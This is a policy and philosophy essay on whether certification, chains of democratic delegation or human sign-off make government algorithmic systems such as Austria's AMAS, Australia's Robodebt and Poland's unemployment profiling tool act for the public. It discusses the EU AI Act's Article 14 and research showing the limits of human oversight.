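On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, September 2026). A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord's audits may turn out to be as thorough as those in Illinois, but no official has to act on them.

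| Procedure | Who starts it | What someone checks | Who decides | What the result states | Where affected people appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | Provider | Its own quality system and technical documents | The provider | The system conforms to the Act | As people at risk of harm |
| EU notified body (some biometric systems) | Provider | The same things | The notified body or a public authority | The quality system and documents meet the requirements | As people at risk of harm |
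| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public and some private deployers | Likely harm from a particular use | The deployer, which then notifies an authority | Who might suffer harm, and the planned response | As listed groups whom the deployer may consult |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | Impact, bias and legality, with expert review from level II | Nobody above the programme at levels I and II, deputy head at III, Treasury Board at IV | The system may operate | As clients with a right to information about their case |
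| California SB 813 | Auditor | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | The auditor has demonstrated expertise | Perhaps through consumer, labour or civil society groups |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor | Registration details | Government Operations Agency | The auditor is on the register | As people who can report a bad auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developer | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | An auditor the developer hires | Whether the developer substantially complied | As readers of a redacted report and possible reporters of incidents |
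| White House accord | Company that signed | Internal controls | The company and its external auditor | Nothing with legal effect | In no role they could enforce |

Only the notified-body route and Canada's top two levels require approval from someone outside the team that built or wants the system before it can be used. The others produce information, which may be valuable, or regulate the people who produce it.

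### Who writes the technical standards

The AI Act's requirements are broad. For instance, training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and accuracy must be appropriate to the system's purpose. Somebody has to turn these requirements into tests that an engineer can run.

In the EU that work goes mainly to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. The European Commission asks them for a standard, committees of experts draft it, and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers can use other methods, but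 must then prove that these are good enough. Following the standard can also spare a provider from outside assessment, as under the biometrics rules. The standards for the AI Act fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the Omnibus delay.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. These bodies have long experience with product safety but little with fundamental rights. Companies can pay employees to attend years of committee meetings, while consumer and civil society groups often lack the money and staff to do so.

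Defenders of the standards bodies point out that an EU regulation of 2012 requires European standards organisations to help consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations take part, and that the EU funds some of these groups to do so. The AI Act also requires participants in standard-setting to seek a "balanced representation of interests". The Commission decides which standards to request and whether to accept them. Defenders also argue that a committee of engineers probably knows better than a parliament how to measure a model's robustness.

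That last point is stronger for robustness than for fairness. Amsterdam got different answers from two measures of bias about which group its early model treated worse, and the city could not use engineering knowledge to decide which error mattered more. If a harmonised standard prescribed one of the measures, its drafters would have made that choice for every provider in Europe that wanted the presumption of conformity. Someone may have to make it, and a common rule has advantages, but the drafters would be deciding what applicants are owed as well as how to measure it.

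A consumer group on a standards committee may speak for consumers, and a national delegation may speak for its country's standards body, whose members are often companies. Adding more groups would widen the range of interests on the committee, but it would not show that anyone had authorised the committee as a whole to decide for the people the systems will score. If the committee has that authority, it probably comes from the legislature that gave harmonised standards their legal effect, so one would have to trace it through the Commission and back to voters.

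The American laws rely on similar sources. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where these exist, and Illinois refers to generally accepted auditing standards. In California, the working groups that advise on SB 813's criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are on a separate list of groups the agency should consult "as appropriate", and it can meet that duty without consulting any of them.

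### The case for licensing before use

A real licence would be stricter than most of these procedures, since nobody could use the system until a public authority had approved it. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for this in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They observe that the law has mostly reacted to AI after it has hurt people, often people with few means of redress. They propose that a company wanting to deploy a high-risk system should first have to prove to a licensing agency that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

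Who bears that burden matters a great deal. Suppose a welfare office uses a model that wrongly flags single mothers more often than other people. Under the usual rules, a mother who suspects this must first find out that a model exists, then get data about thousands of other applicants, a statistician and a lawyer. Even if she wins, she may have spent a year without an income by then. Under a licensing rule, the office or its supplier would have to show beforehand, using data it already has, that the model did not do this. If it could not, it would not get the licence, and she would not need to find out about the model or challenge it.

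Licensing also raises the question of purpose earlier. Malgieri and Pasquale would require developers to justify a system's purpose as well as its performance. An agency applying their test to Smart Check could have asked whether a city should score its poorest residents for suspicion at all. The Participation Council asked this, but it had no power to make the city answer before the pilot.

One objection to licensing is that large companies can afford applications more easily than small ones. Another is that an agency short of experts may rely on tests that the applicant designed. A licence can also become outdated when the provider updates the model or when the population changes. These are reasons to design the agency carefully and to make licences expire, but they do not seem strong enough to prefer waiting for harm in high-risk cases. The AI Act's self-assessment partly applies the same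 idea, since the provider must write down a justification before use, but the provider also judges that justification.

A defender of licensing has no need to claim that licensed systems represent anybody. Like a driving licence, an AI licence would be a permission, and it could protect people without making the system act for them. (A licence might also work as a way of selecting an agent people can trust, which is a different argument for it.)

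### In whose name the certificates speak

The EU's declaration of conformity comes closest to mentioning representation. The provider issues it under its sole responsibility, and it must name the person who signs and indicate "on behalf of whom" they sign. That person signs on behalf of the provider, whether it is a software company or a city that built its own fraud-detection model. Nothing on the form concerns the people whose files the model will search. The notified body's certificate records that the documents and quality system passed examination, not whose interests the system serves.

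Canada's directive applies to decisions that departments already have the authority to make. It defines an administrative decision as one that "an authorized official" makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown. A department must therefore have the power to refuse a benefit before it can automate the refusal. When the deputy head approves a level III system, she lets the department use that system to exercise its power. If the department makes such decisions in the name of Canadians, it did so before it had the system, and it would keep its power if she withdrew her approval.

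The Californian disclaimers support the same conclusion, though they do not prove that no approved system could represent anyone. A legislature can refuse to endorse a system for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. But the statute disclaims even a recommendation, which counts against any argument that a Californian audit shows the state has adopted the system's acts. The stronger certificate in the early drafts of SB 813 would not have helped that argument, because it concerned whether the developer had been careful. Its main effect on an injured person would have been to make her case against the developer harder to win.

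A regulator's approval allows an AI system to be used but does not make the system a representative of the public, even if the regulator acts for the public and its approval is the public's way of accepting the system. The same is true of medicines. Officials who license a new drug may well be acting for patients, and patients may have good reason to accept their decision. But neither the drug nor its manufacturer, which remains a seller, represents patients as a result, however much the drug helps them.

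### Whether a duty to consult would change this

The procedures so far involve little input from affected people before approval. Legislators could change that by requiring the involvement of affected groups, which is only a suggestion in the AI Act, or by requiring California's agency to consult consumer organisations in every case.

A duty to consult affected people would make it more likely that their wishes change a system, as some of the Participation Council's comments did in Amsterdam. But it would only require listening. The city also listened to the council's objection to the whole project, so an agency checking the city's paperwork against a consultation rule would have found that it had complied.

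Giving the council a veto would have been a bigger change, because the city would then have needed consent from people with some claim to speak for applicants. But that consent would have let the city use the system without giving applicants control over it. Similarly, if a tenants' association agrees to cameras in the stairwell because of burglaries, the landlord still owns the cameras and decides who watches the footage.

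For the same meeting to produce a mandate, the tenants would have to appoint someone to run the cameras for them, on terms they set and could revoke. A welfare council could in theory do the same with a model, for example by commissioning one to look for people whom the city had wrongly refused. Agreeing to Smart Check would not have created such a mandate. If the council had agreed on condition that the city explain every flag to the person concerned, it would have represented applicants well by bargaining for them, but the model would still have scored their files for the city.

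## The chain of delegation from voters to a deployed system

Amsterdam's welfare model served the city government, which is supposed to serve its residents, including those who claim benefits. This supports a better argument for representation than any certificate could. Voters elect a parliament to decide on their behalf, parliament passes a law that gives an agency a task, and the agency adopts a computer system to help with it. If each step passes on the voters' mandate, authorisation at every step would be enough to make the system act for them, even if they have never heard of it.

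People already accept this reasoning when a human is at the end of the chain. Nobody votes for the clerk who decides a benefit claim, but her decision is still an act of the state, which in a democracy claims to act in its citizens' name. If an election, a statute and an appointment are enough for the clerk, it seems arbitrary to ask more of a program that does part of her job. A citizen who dislikes the program's results can appeal, go to court or vote for a party that promises to change the law, as she could if the clerk had produced them.

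The delegation argument relies on a mandate, not just a permission, but its defenders must show that each body was entitled to pass its mandate on and that the system's outputs fall within that mandate. This can be difficult because statutes rarely mention the systems that agencies later build.

### The German doctrine of legitimation

German constitutional lawyers have worked out the idea of a chain in the most detail. Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority derives from the people. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a legal scholar who sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1983 to 1996, took this to mean that an unbroken chain of legitimation must connect every exercise of public power to the people.

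Böckenförde distinguished the legitimation of officials from the legitimation of what they do. Officials get personal legitimation from a series of elections and appointments. Voters elect the parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and the ministers or their subordinates appoint everyone else. Officials' decisions get substantive legitimation from parliament's laws and from the instructions of a minister who answers to parliament. More of one can partly make up for less of the other, as long as the people have enough influence overall. For example, nobody may tell a judge how to decide a case, but the law binds her closely.

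The court applied this doctrine strictly in 1995. The state of Schleswig-Holstein had let conciliation boards make binding decisions on many staffing and organisational matters, and public employees' representatives had as many seats on these boards as their employers. The court held that decisions with a significant effect on public duties had to stay with people whose authority traced back to the voters. In 2002, in a case about two water associations, it accepted looser arrangements for some self-governing bodies, as long as a statute defined their powers and officials with personal legitimation supervised them.

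A computer program holds no appointment, so it cannot have personal legitimation of its own. Under the doctrine, legitimation would depend instead on whether an official decided to use the program and how far laws and instructions settle what it does. An agency could pass this test with a simple program that applies a formula from the statute. The test would be harder to pass with a program whose important settings came from a contractor, because neither parliament nor the minister would have determined them.

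### From a statute to a threshold

A system that Austria's public employment service (AMS) planned to introduce in January 2021 shows how many settings there can be. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), described it in a judgment. Parliament had told AMS to match workers with jobs as completely, sustainably and economically as possible, to be thrifty, and to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. AMS advisers already discussed prospects with each job seeker, and AMS decided that a statistical model should estimate those prospects before the discussion.

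The model, called AMAS, used ten kinds of information: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. It did not use motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It calculated the probability that the person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period, and sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium and low chances.

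*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), by Doris Allhutter and colleagues, gives the thresholds for each group. A person had high chances if the model estimated a probability above 66 per cent that she would work at least 90 days in the next seven months, and low chances if it estimated a probability below 25 per cent that she would work at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else was in the medium group, on which AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training.

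A goal in a statute had become a count of days in work and then a pair of percentages, and Parliament had chosen neither the count nor the percentages. Counting days treats a summer in a hotel kitchen as equal to the first three months of a permanent job. Using sex as a predictor may make the forecast more accurate, because employers treat women differently, but it also means a woman can get a lower score than a man with the same record.

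The thresholds also settled a conflict in the statute between thrift and the duty towards people at particular risk. Suppose AMS has 100 training places. If it gives them to people with a 20 per cent chance of finding work, and the course raises that chance to 30 per cent, about 10 more of them find jobs. If it gives them to people with a 50 per cent chance, and the course raises that to 65 per cent, about 15 more find jobs. Thrift is a reason to choose the second group, and the duty towards people at particular risk is a reason to choose the first. Parliament asked for both without saying how to weigh them, so whoever set the thresholds had to decide.

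### Whether authority passes across the gap

The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that government agencies normally have to help decide what the public is trying to achieve. Officials cannot simply look for the best means to parliament's ends, because parliaments leave those ends vague and sometimes in conflict. Richardson sees a danger of domination, in which officials impose their own aims on citizens. But he thinks officials can still act for citizens if they continue the public's reasoning about its aims, stay within the law, remain open to citizens' arguments and can be corrected by parliament.

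If Richardson is right, a value choice by an unelected official does not automatically break the chain of delegation. An employer who asks her gardener for "something colourful" leaves the choice of flowers to him, and if he plants tulips, he does so on her behalf. Similarly, if parliament knowingly left AMS to balance thrift against need, and AMS officials did so openly, their authority plausibly came from parliament.

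But a system can also have settings that nobody in the chain chose. If the gardener's supplier sends the wrong bulbs and nobody notices, the employer did not choose the flowers that come up, even through her gardener. She can ratify the mistake later. Similarly, if a programmer leaves a setting at its default value, a responsible official would have to ratify it.

A supplier may also make the choice deliberately. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, discusses COMPAS, a privately owned tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The head of the company that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different conception of fairness, and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Before such software existed, nobody could have done this without going through legislatures or courts. The judges'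 authority to decide on bail does not by itself give the company authority to decide what fairness means for all of them.

Elected politicians could close some of these gaps by choosing the important settings themselves. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review by a master's student, suggests that representatives may become the architects of automated decision systems, guiding how contested ideas such as fairness are translated into technical parameters. Austria's parliament could have debated the 25 per cent threshold and written it into law. But it could not have debated every setting, and a fixed number might have become a poor choice when the labour market changed. It would be more practical for parliament to make the choices that decide who gains and who loses, and to require the agency to report the rest.

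### AMAS in the Austrian courts

The Austrian courts considered a narrower version of this question, which was how specific a law must be before an agency can use such a model. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. As the Verwaltungsgerichtshof recounts, the authority objected that the statute set only general goals. The authority argued that profiling produced new information about people, and that a law had to provide for this expressly. It also feared that advisers would simply adopt the model's results, even though internal guidelines left the final decision to them.

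The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that the statute allowed AMS to process the data, and that AMAS did not make automated decisions because the advisers made the final decisions.

On 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside, although it agreed with part of it. Processing the data was lawful because the statute clearly described AMS's task and listed the data it could use. Parliament did not have to describe the processing itself. However, EU data protection law generally prohibits automated decisions unless a specific legal provision allows them and protects the people concerned. Two weeks earlier, in a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a score is itself a decision if someone else relies on it heavily when deciding. So if the score largely determined a job seeker's group, AMAS was making the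 decision even though advisers had the last word, and the AMS statute contained no provision allowing that. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the scores, so it had to hear the case again.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the model using other information. It did not allow an ordinary appeal, so the data protection authority could file only an extraordinary one.

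Eurofound adds that the decision supports the continued use of AMAS. However, AMS had already deleted the system in autumn 2020, losing an investment of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive it (AMS's *Datenschutz und Innovation vereinbar* (2025)). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* also reports that the project remains abandoned.

The 2023 judgment suggests that the authority a system needs depends on how much it decides. A general task can be enough authority for a tool that informs an adviser, while a tool that effectively takes the decision needs a law that explicitly authorises it. This fits the idea of a chain, since a larger transfer of power calls for a clearer act of transfer. But the courts were applying data protection law, and their rulings do not show that the thresholds reflected any decision by voters or parliament.

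Austrian judges can be stricter about a formula that changes what people receive. In a later case, AMS had deducted a 3 per cent insurance contribution when calculating a low earner's unemployment benefit, although she did not have to pay it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled in her favour, and AMS expected to pay about €135 million to some 100,000 people. According to Kopf in 5min.at's *Urteil gefällt*, the court said the legislature should have set out such a deduction more clearly in the law.

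### Robodebt

AMS had a statute that could plausibly support its model. Australia's welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, had the cabinet's approval but no lawful basis. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used annual income figures from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program divided each person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared this with the income they had reported.

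The method gives the wrong answer for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The program divides her annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. It then calculates that she owes money. To avoid paying, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

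A royal commission reported in 2023 on how this had happened. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that calculating debts in this way would not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary, and ministers approved it. In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one such debt invalid because averaged income did not show that the woman concerned owed the money. In 2021 a judge approving the settlement of a class action put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. (Lazar writes that the averaging rule had been deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s, but the 2019 declaration rested on the lack of evidence for the debt.)

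Robodebt was officially approved under a government with elections, a parliament and ministers, but the chain of delegation was still broken, because the department's power to recover debts came from a statute and the cabinet could not extend that power by agreeing to a proposal. Approval by elected politicians does not guarantee lawful authority, let alone representation.

Parliament might have repaired the chain by legalising income averaging, but the student in the example would then have owed the same wrong amount under a valid law. A complete chain of delegation would not have made the rule accurate or fair, so anyone judging such a scheme needs other standards too.

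### Lazar's three standards

Lazar, a political philosopher, separates three standards for judging power. Power has substantive justification if it serves good enough ends. It has procedural legitimacy (a narrower idea than legitimacy in general) if those who hold it keep within limits, follow clear and consistent rules, give people a chance to defend themselves, and face challenge and replacement if they fail. It has proper authority if the right people exercise it, which for government means people the governed have democratically authorised.

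Success on one standard does not make up for failure on another. A benevolent dictator might spend public money wisely and follow his own rules exactly, but his subjects would still have reason to object to being ruled by a dictator. Conversely, a law legalising Robodebt could have given officials the authority to use income averaging without giving the rule a good justification. The actual scheme failed all three standards, because it claimed money people did not owe, made them disprove the debts and had no basis in law.

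Lazar also argues that citizens must be able to check whether power meets the standards of legitimacy and authority. He imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer, and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up some litter and claims to be a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority over you, because you cannot establish that she has it. Even if she does have authority and merely cannot prove it, you would have no more reason to obey her than to obey an impostor, so her authority would be of little use.

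He compares authorisation to consent, which is doubtful if the person giving it does not know what she is consenting to. The comparison fits Robodebt closely. If ministers approved the scheme without knowing of the legal advice against it, their own authorisation was uninformed, apart from any question about the public.

Lazar asks for explanations that would let a reasonably competent citizen tell whether officials are using power properly. Citizens would not all need to understand the mathematics. For AMAS, the explanations would include who chose the thresholds, under what legal power, and why the medium group should get the most expensive help. Lazar wants an audit trail that leads from each decision through the people who authorised it "all the way back to the sovereign authority of we the people". He also wants the reasons behind a system's design to be public. He argues that officials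 represent citizens when they act in their name, and that citizens then appear to endorse the values those officials build into a system.

His condition is demanding, but even meeting it would not create authority where none exists. If an audit trail for a bail tool ended at a software company's office, it would have served its purpose by exposing the gap, but someone with authority would still have to make the decision or adopt it.

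### Beginning with the governed

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, applies the same standards to the online platforms and other software through which people deal with one another. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, objects to Lazar starting with those who govern and asking what gives them the right. She would start with the governed and ask how their rights limit what anyone may do to them. She argues that finding the appropriate ruler is not enough to make government just.

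Much of Jørgensen's argument concerns options that exist only because an institution provides them. Nobody can marry or get a credit card unless an institution recognises them as eligible. American women could not get credit in their own name until 1974, and no police were needed to enforce this because the option did not exist for them. Jørgensen draws on Iris Marion Young and other feminist philosophers, who noticed that such exclusions can come from many people's habits and rules without any single ruler ordering them.

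A subsidised training place is an option of this kind. The question of whether AMS had authority to set its thresholds concerns parliament and the agency. If we start from a 55-year-old woman in the low group, the questions are instead what help someone in her position must have if the state is not to write her off, and what influence she should have over the rules. An unbroken chain of delegation would not answer either question, because voters could authorise a government that promised to spend nothing on people like her, and that would not cancel whatever rights she has.

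Lazar could accept much of this, since his procedural standard already gives individuals a right to challenge decisions. But he thinks that duties of explanation are owed primarily to the political community, and that a person may often have no valid complaint about an unauthorised decision if it was substantively justified. Jørgensen puts the person whom the decision concerns first, though she does not deny that it matters who governs. Her objection counts against treating authorisation as sufficient, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

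### The system as an instrument

A defender of the chain may say that software shouldn't have to meet this standard. They would argue that an AI system is an instrument of an office, like a calculator or a filing cabinet. We don't expect such tools to represent voters, and they need no standing of their own as long as the office has a mandate. Albania's Constitutional Court took roughly this view of Diella when it held that using a technological tool cannot transfer a public power.

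If the instrument view is right, the original argument for sufficiency fails as stated, because it concluded that the system represents the voters, and on this view the system represents nobody. The chain could show at most that the office represents the voters when it uses the system. A defender can accept this correction without giving up much, because the voters' mandate still covers what the office does with its tools.

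Whether a system is just a tool depends on how people use it. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests looking at effective control. If a system applies rules that people have programmed into it, or if those who design or deploy it can effectively control it, those people exercise the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale they cannot effectively control, the system may be exercising power itself. He does not think this requires the system to be conscious or a moral agent. He also thinks it matters little whether a system counts as AI, so his test can be applied to Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, and AMAS, which used a statistical regression.

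Both were instruments by this test, because officials could have changed the averaging rule or the thresholds whenever they liked. Suppose instead that an employment agency gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to get as many people into work as possible. The agent decides which courses to offer to whom and revises its approach every week, while the staff see only the monthly totals. They can switch it off, but they cannot tell whether it is neglecting older job seekers. The agency would rightly be responsible for the results, but it would be a stretch to say that the agency had decided to neglect anyone, or that its mandate from parliament had guided the agent's choices.

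The instrument view is therefore right that software needs no representative standing of its own, but the office must still examine the choices built into it. A minister who defends a threshold by calling the model a mere tool accepts that she must justify the threshold herself.

### Legitimacy without representation

Some philosophers would drop the question of representation altogether. Critics of international charities often complain that these organisations do not represent the poor people they speak about. In a 2014 article, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argues that it is irrelevant that nobody elected Oxfam. She thinks critics should ask instead whether charities misuse their power, for instance by drawing attention away from more urgent problems. Having a good claim to represent people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a charity to avoid such misuse.

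Her standard works well for Robodebt. A department misuses its power when it claims money from people who do not owe it and makes them prove so with old payslips, no matter whom it represents. The student in the example can know that something has gone wrong, and a court can help her, without a theory of representation.

As a charity, Oxfam can do most of its work without claiming a mandate from anyone. The department, however, is a public agency. It could demand repayment only because a statute gave it that power, and the statute binds people because a parliament passed it in their name. An agency that relies on this chain to claim its powers cannot dismiss questions about the chain as irrelevant.

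Theories of legitimacy also differ in how much they depend on representation. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, separate descriptive theories, which study how a government gets people to recognise its authority, from theories about whether it deserves that recognition. Some of the latter base legitimacy on the quality of decisions, so a very good algorithm could in principle be legitimate even if it represented nobody. Others base it on the will of the governed. Philip Pettit, for example, thinks that power is legitimate when citizens have equal access to a system of influence that steers government in a direction they all welcome. A person who loses out under such a system can attribute it to bad luck rather than to someone else's control over her. Anyone who applies Pettit's standard to AMAS still has to ask what influence job seekers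 had, so much of the question about representation remains.

The debate over "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, raises the same issue for systems that would govern more directly. John Danaher argued in 2016 that such rule threatens legitimacy because people cannot understand its decisions well enough to take part in them. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not wrong in itself, but undermines the legitimacy of human rulers because it violates obligations they owe to the public. An algorithm does not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a different argument.

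Volkov's conclusion has less force where the instrument view holds, because the obligations then belong to the people who use the system. Before AMS had a model, it already owed job seekers a reason for putting them in one group and not another, and using a model would not have removed that duty. The problem he raises becomes serious only if nobody effectively controls the system, because there may then be no one who could give the reason.

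## Human sign-off and oversight of individual decisions

Many agencies try to keep control of a system by having a named employee approve or reject each of its recommendations. Amsterdam promised in its register entry for Smart Check that employees would make the final decisions, and AMS's guidelines left final decisions to its advisers. Signing off on each case supports a better argument for representation than approving a whole system, because the person who signs has the authority to decide the individual case.

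### What a signature adds

The argument starts from the power to decide claims, which a welfare officer has by statute and appointment. When she signs a model's recommendation, she adopts it as her decision, so it carries whatever representative standing she has, no matter who or what drafted it. People already treat a signed judgment as the judge's decision, even if her clerk wrote it.

Even if the argument works, an official's signature can pass on only the standing the official already has. Whether it passes on even that depends on which of two meanings "adopts" has.

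A signature usually binds the office legally even if the signer has not read the document, but a statute could give an AI system's outputs the same effect without one. The signature adds something only if it shows that a person with authority considered the case and adopted the system's recommendation as her own judgement.

### Conditions for adopting a recommendation

Adoption in this fuller sense, like ratification, requires knowledge and the freedom to refuse. An official with a queue of files also needs time and competence.

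Suppose a model recommends stopping a man's housing benefit. The officer sees a score of 0.71 and a button marked "approve". To adopt the recommendation, she has to know its grounds, for example that two databases give different addresses for him, but not the mathematics behind the score. She needs enough time to find out that the second address is his mother's, where he stayed after an operation, and enough training to know how the rules treat temporary absences. She must also be able to reject the recommendation without harming her own position, so a formal power to refuse is not enough if her manager counts rejections against her.

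*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests for attributing a system's behaviour to a human. Tracking requires the behaviour to respond to the human's reasons, and tracing requires it to lead back to someone who understood it and could have influenced it. A signature names someone, but it meets the tracing test only if that person had this understanding and influence.

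Ministers sign letters they have barely read, and we still treat the letters as theirs. But they rely on staff who have read the files and can explain why each letter says what it does. When a model produces the decision, it is possible that nobody has considered the case, so the comparison with ministers doesn't show that these conditions are too strict.

An agency could instead adopt the model as a rule. Its director could study the error rates, decide that they are acceptable and order staff to apply the outputs to everyone. The decisions would then belong to the agency without anyone signing them individually, much as they would if it had issued a table of rates. However, an agency that defends its model this way has to defend the rule, and cannot also claim that an official weighed each person's circumstances.

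### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers some of these conditions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

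These rules deal with knowledge, competence and the power to refuse, though only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not mention how much time an overseer should have for each case. Nor does it generally require anyone to examine an output before it takes effect, agree with it or record a reason. The article's purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For some uses, an official who watches a dashboard and can halt the system might be enough to do that, but she would not have adopted any of the decisions it displayed.

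The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But this requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Mistakes in those areas can deprive people of their liberty.

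Article 14 also does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should include such tests. Its authors had run an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after receiving an explanation and using the algorithm for several rounds.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

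Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" oversight. None defined it precisely, but they suggested that the overseer should be able to understand how the algorithm works, disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

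Green then compared these hopes with the research available at the time and concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies expected. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but their decisions were typically worse when they did, for example when they detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust wrong ones more.

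In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to adopt a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. If the score is allowed to change sentences, judges' discretion is a safeguard only if they know when to trust the score, and the research puts that ability in doubt.

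The court's test was stricter than adoption requires. A patient who has an operation because a surgeon recommended it has still made her own decision, as long as she could assess the advice and refuse it, even though she would have decided differently without it. Green's main worry remains, because a judge who cannot tell a good score from a bad one is poorly placed to assess it.

Green also argues that sign-off can move blame onto staff with little power. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective had done his job badly, but he had not chosen the software. The chief, whose force had chosen it, admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

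### Overrides in Poland

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that Polish job centres used a computer-based tool from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and decide what help they could get. Their *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software scored answers to 24 questions and put each person in one of three profiles. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which cut them off from most programmes.

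Counsellors could change the profile. Almost half (49.3 per cent) did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Anyone making a change had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

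HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, although the tool was only supposed to advise them. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. The computer may therefore have made fewer than 99.42 per cent of the decisions.

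Counsellors also influenced results less visibly, because they entered most of the answers. The list of reasons why someone found it hard to take up work did not include homelessness. One counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" for homeless people. Another strategy was to make sure they ended up in the third profile regardless of the automatic score. In such cases the counsellor decided the result, even though the records might show no override.

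The low override rate therefore does not show how much the counsellors decided, or how well they decided, which nobody can judge without knowing how many profiles were wrong.

### What an override rate leaves out

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 outputs from a model, and 100 of them are wrong. The officer who reviews them overrides six, correcting four mistakes and replacing two right answers with wrong ones.

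Her override rate is 6 out of 1,000, or 0.6 per cent. Two thirds of her overrides are correct, but she has caught only 4 of the 100 errors, or 4 per cent. She has also added two errors, so 98 decisions are wrong, and her work has raised the office's accuracy from 90 per cent to 90.2 per cent.

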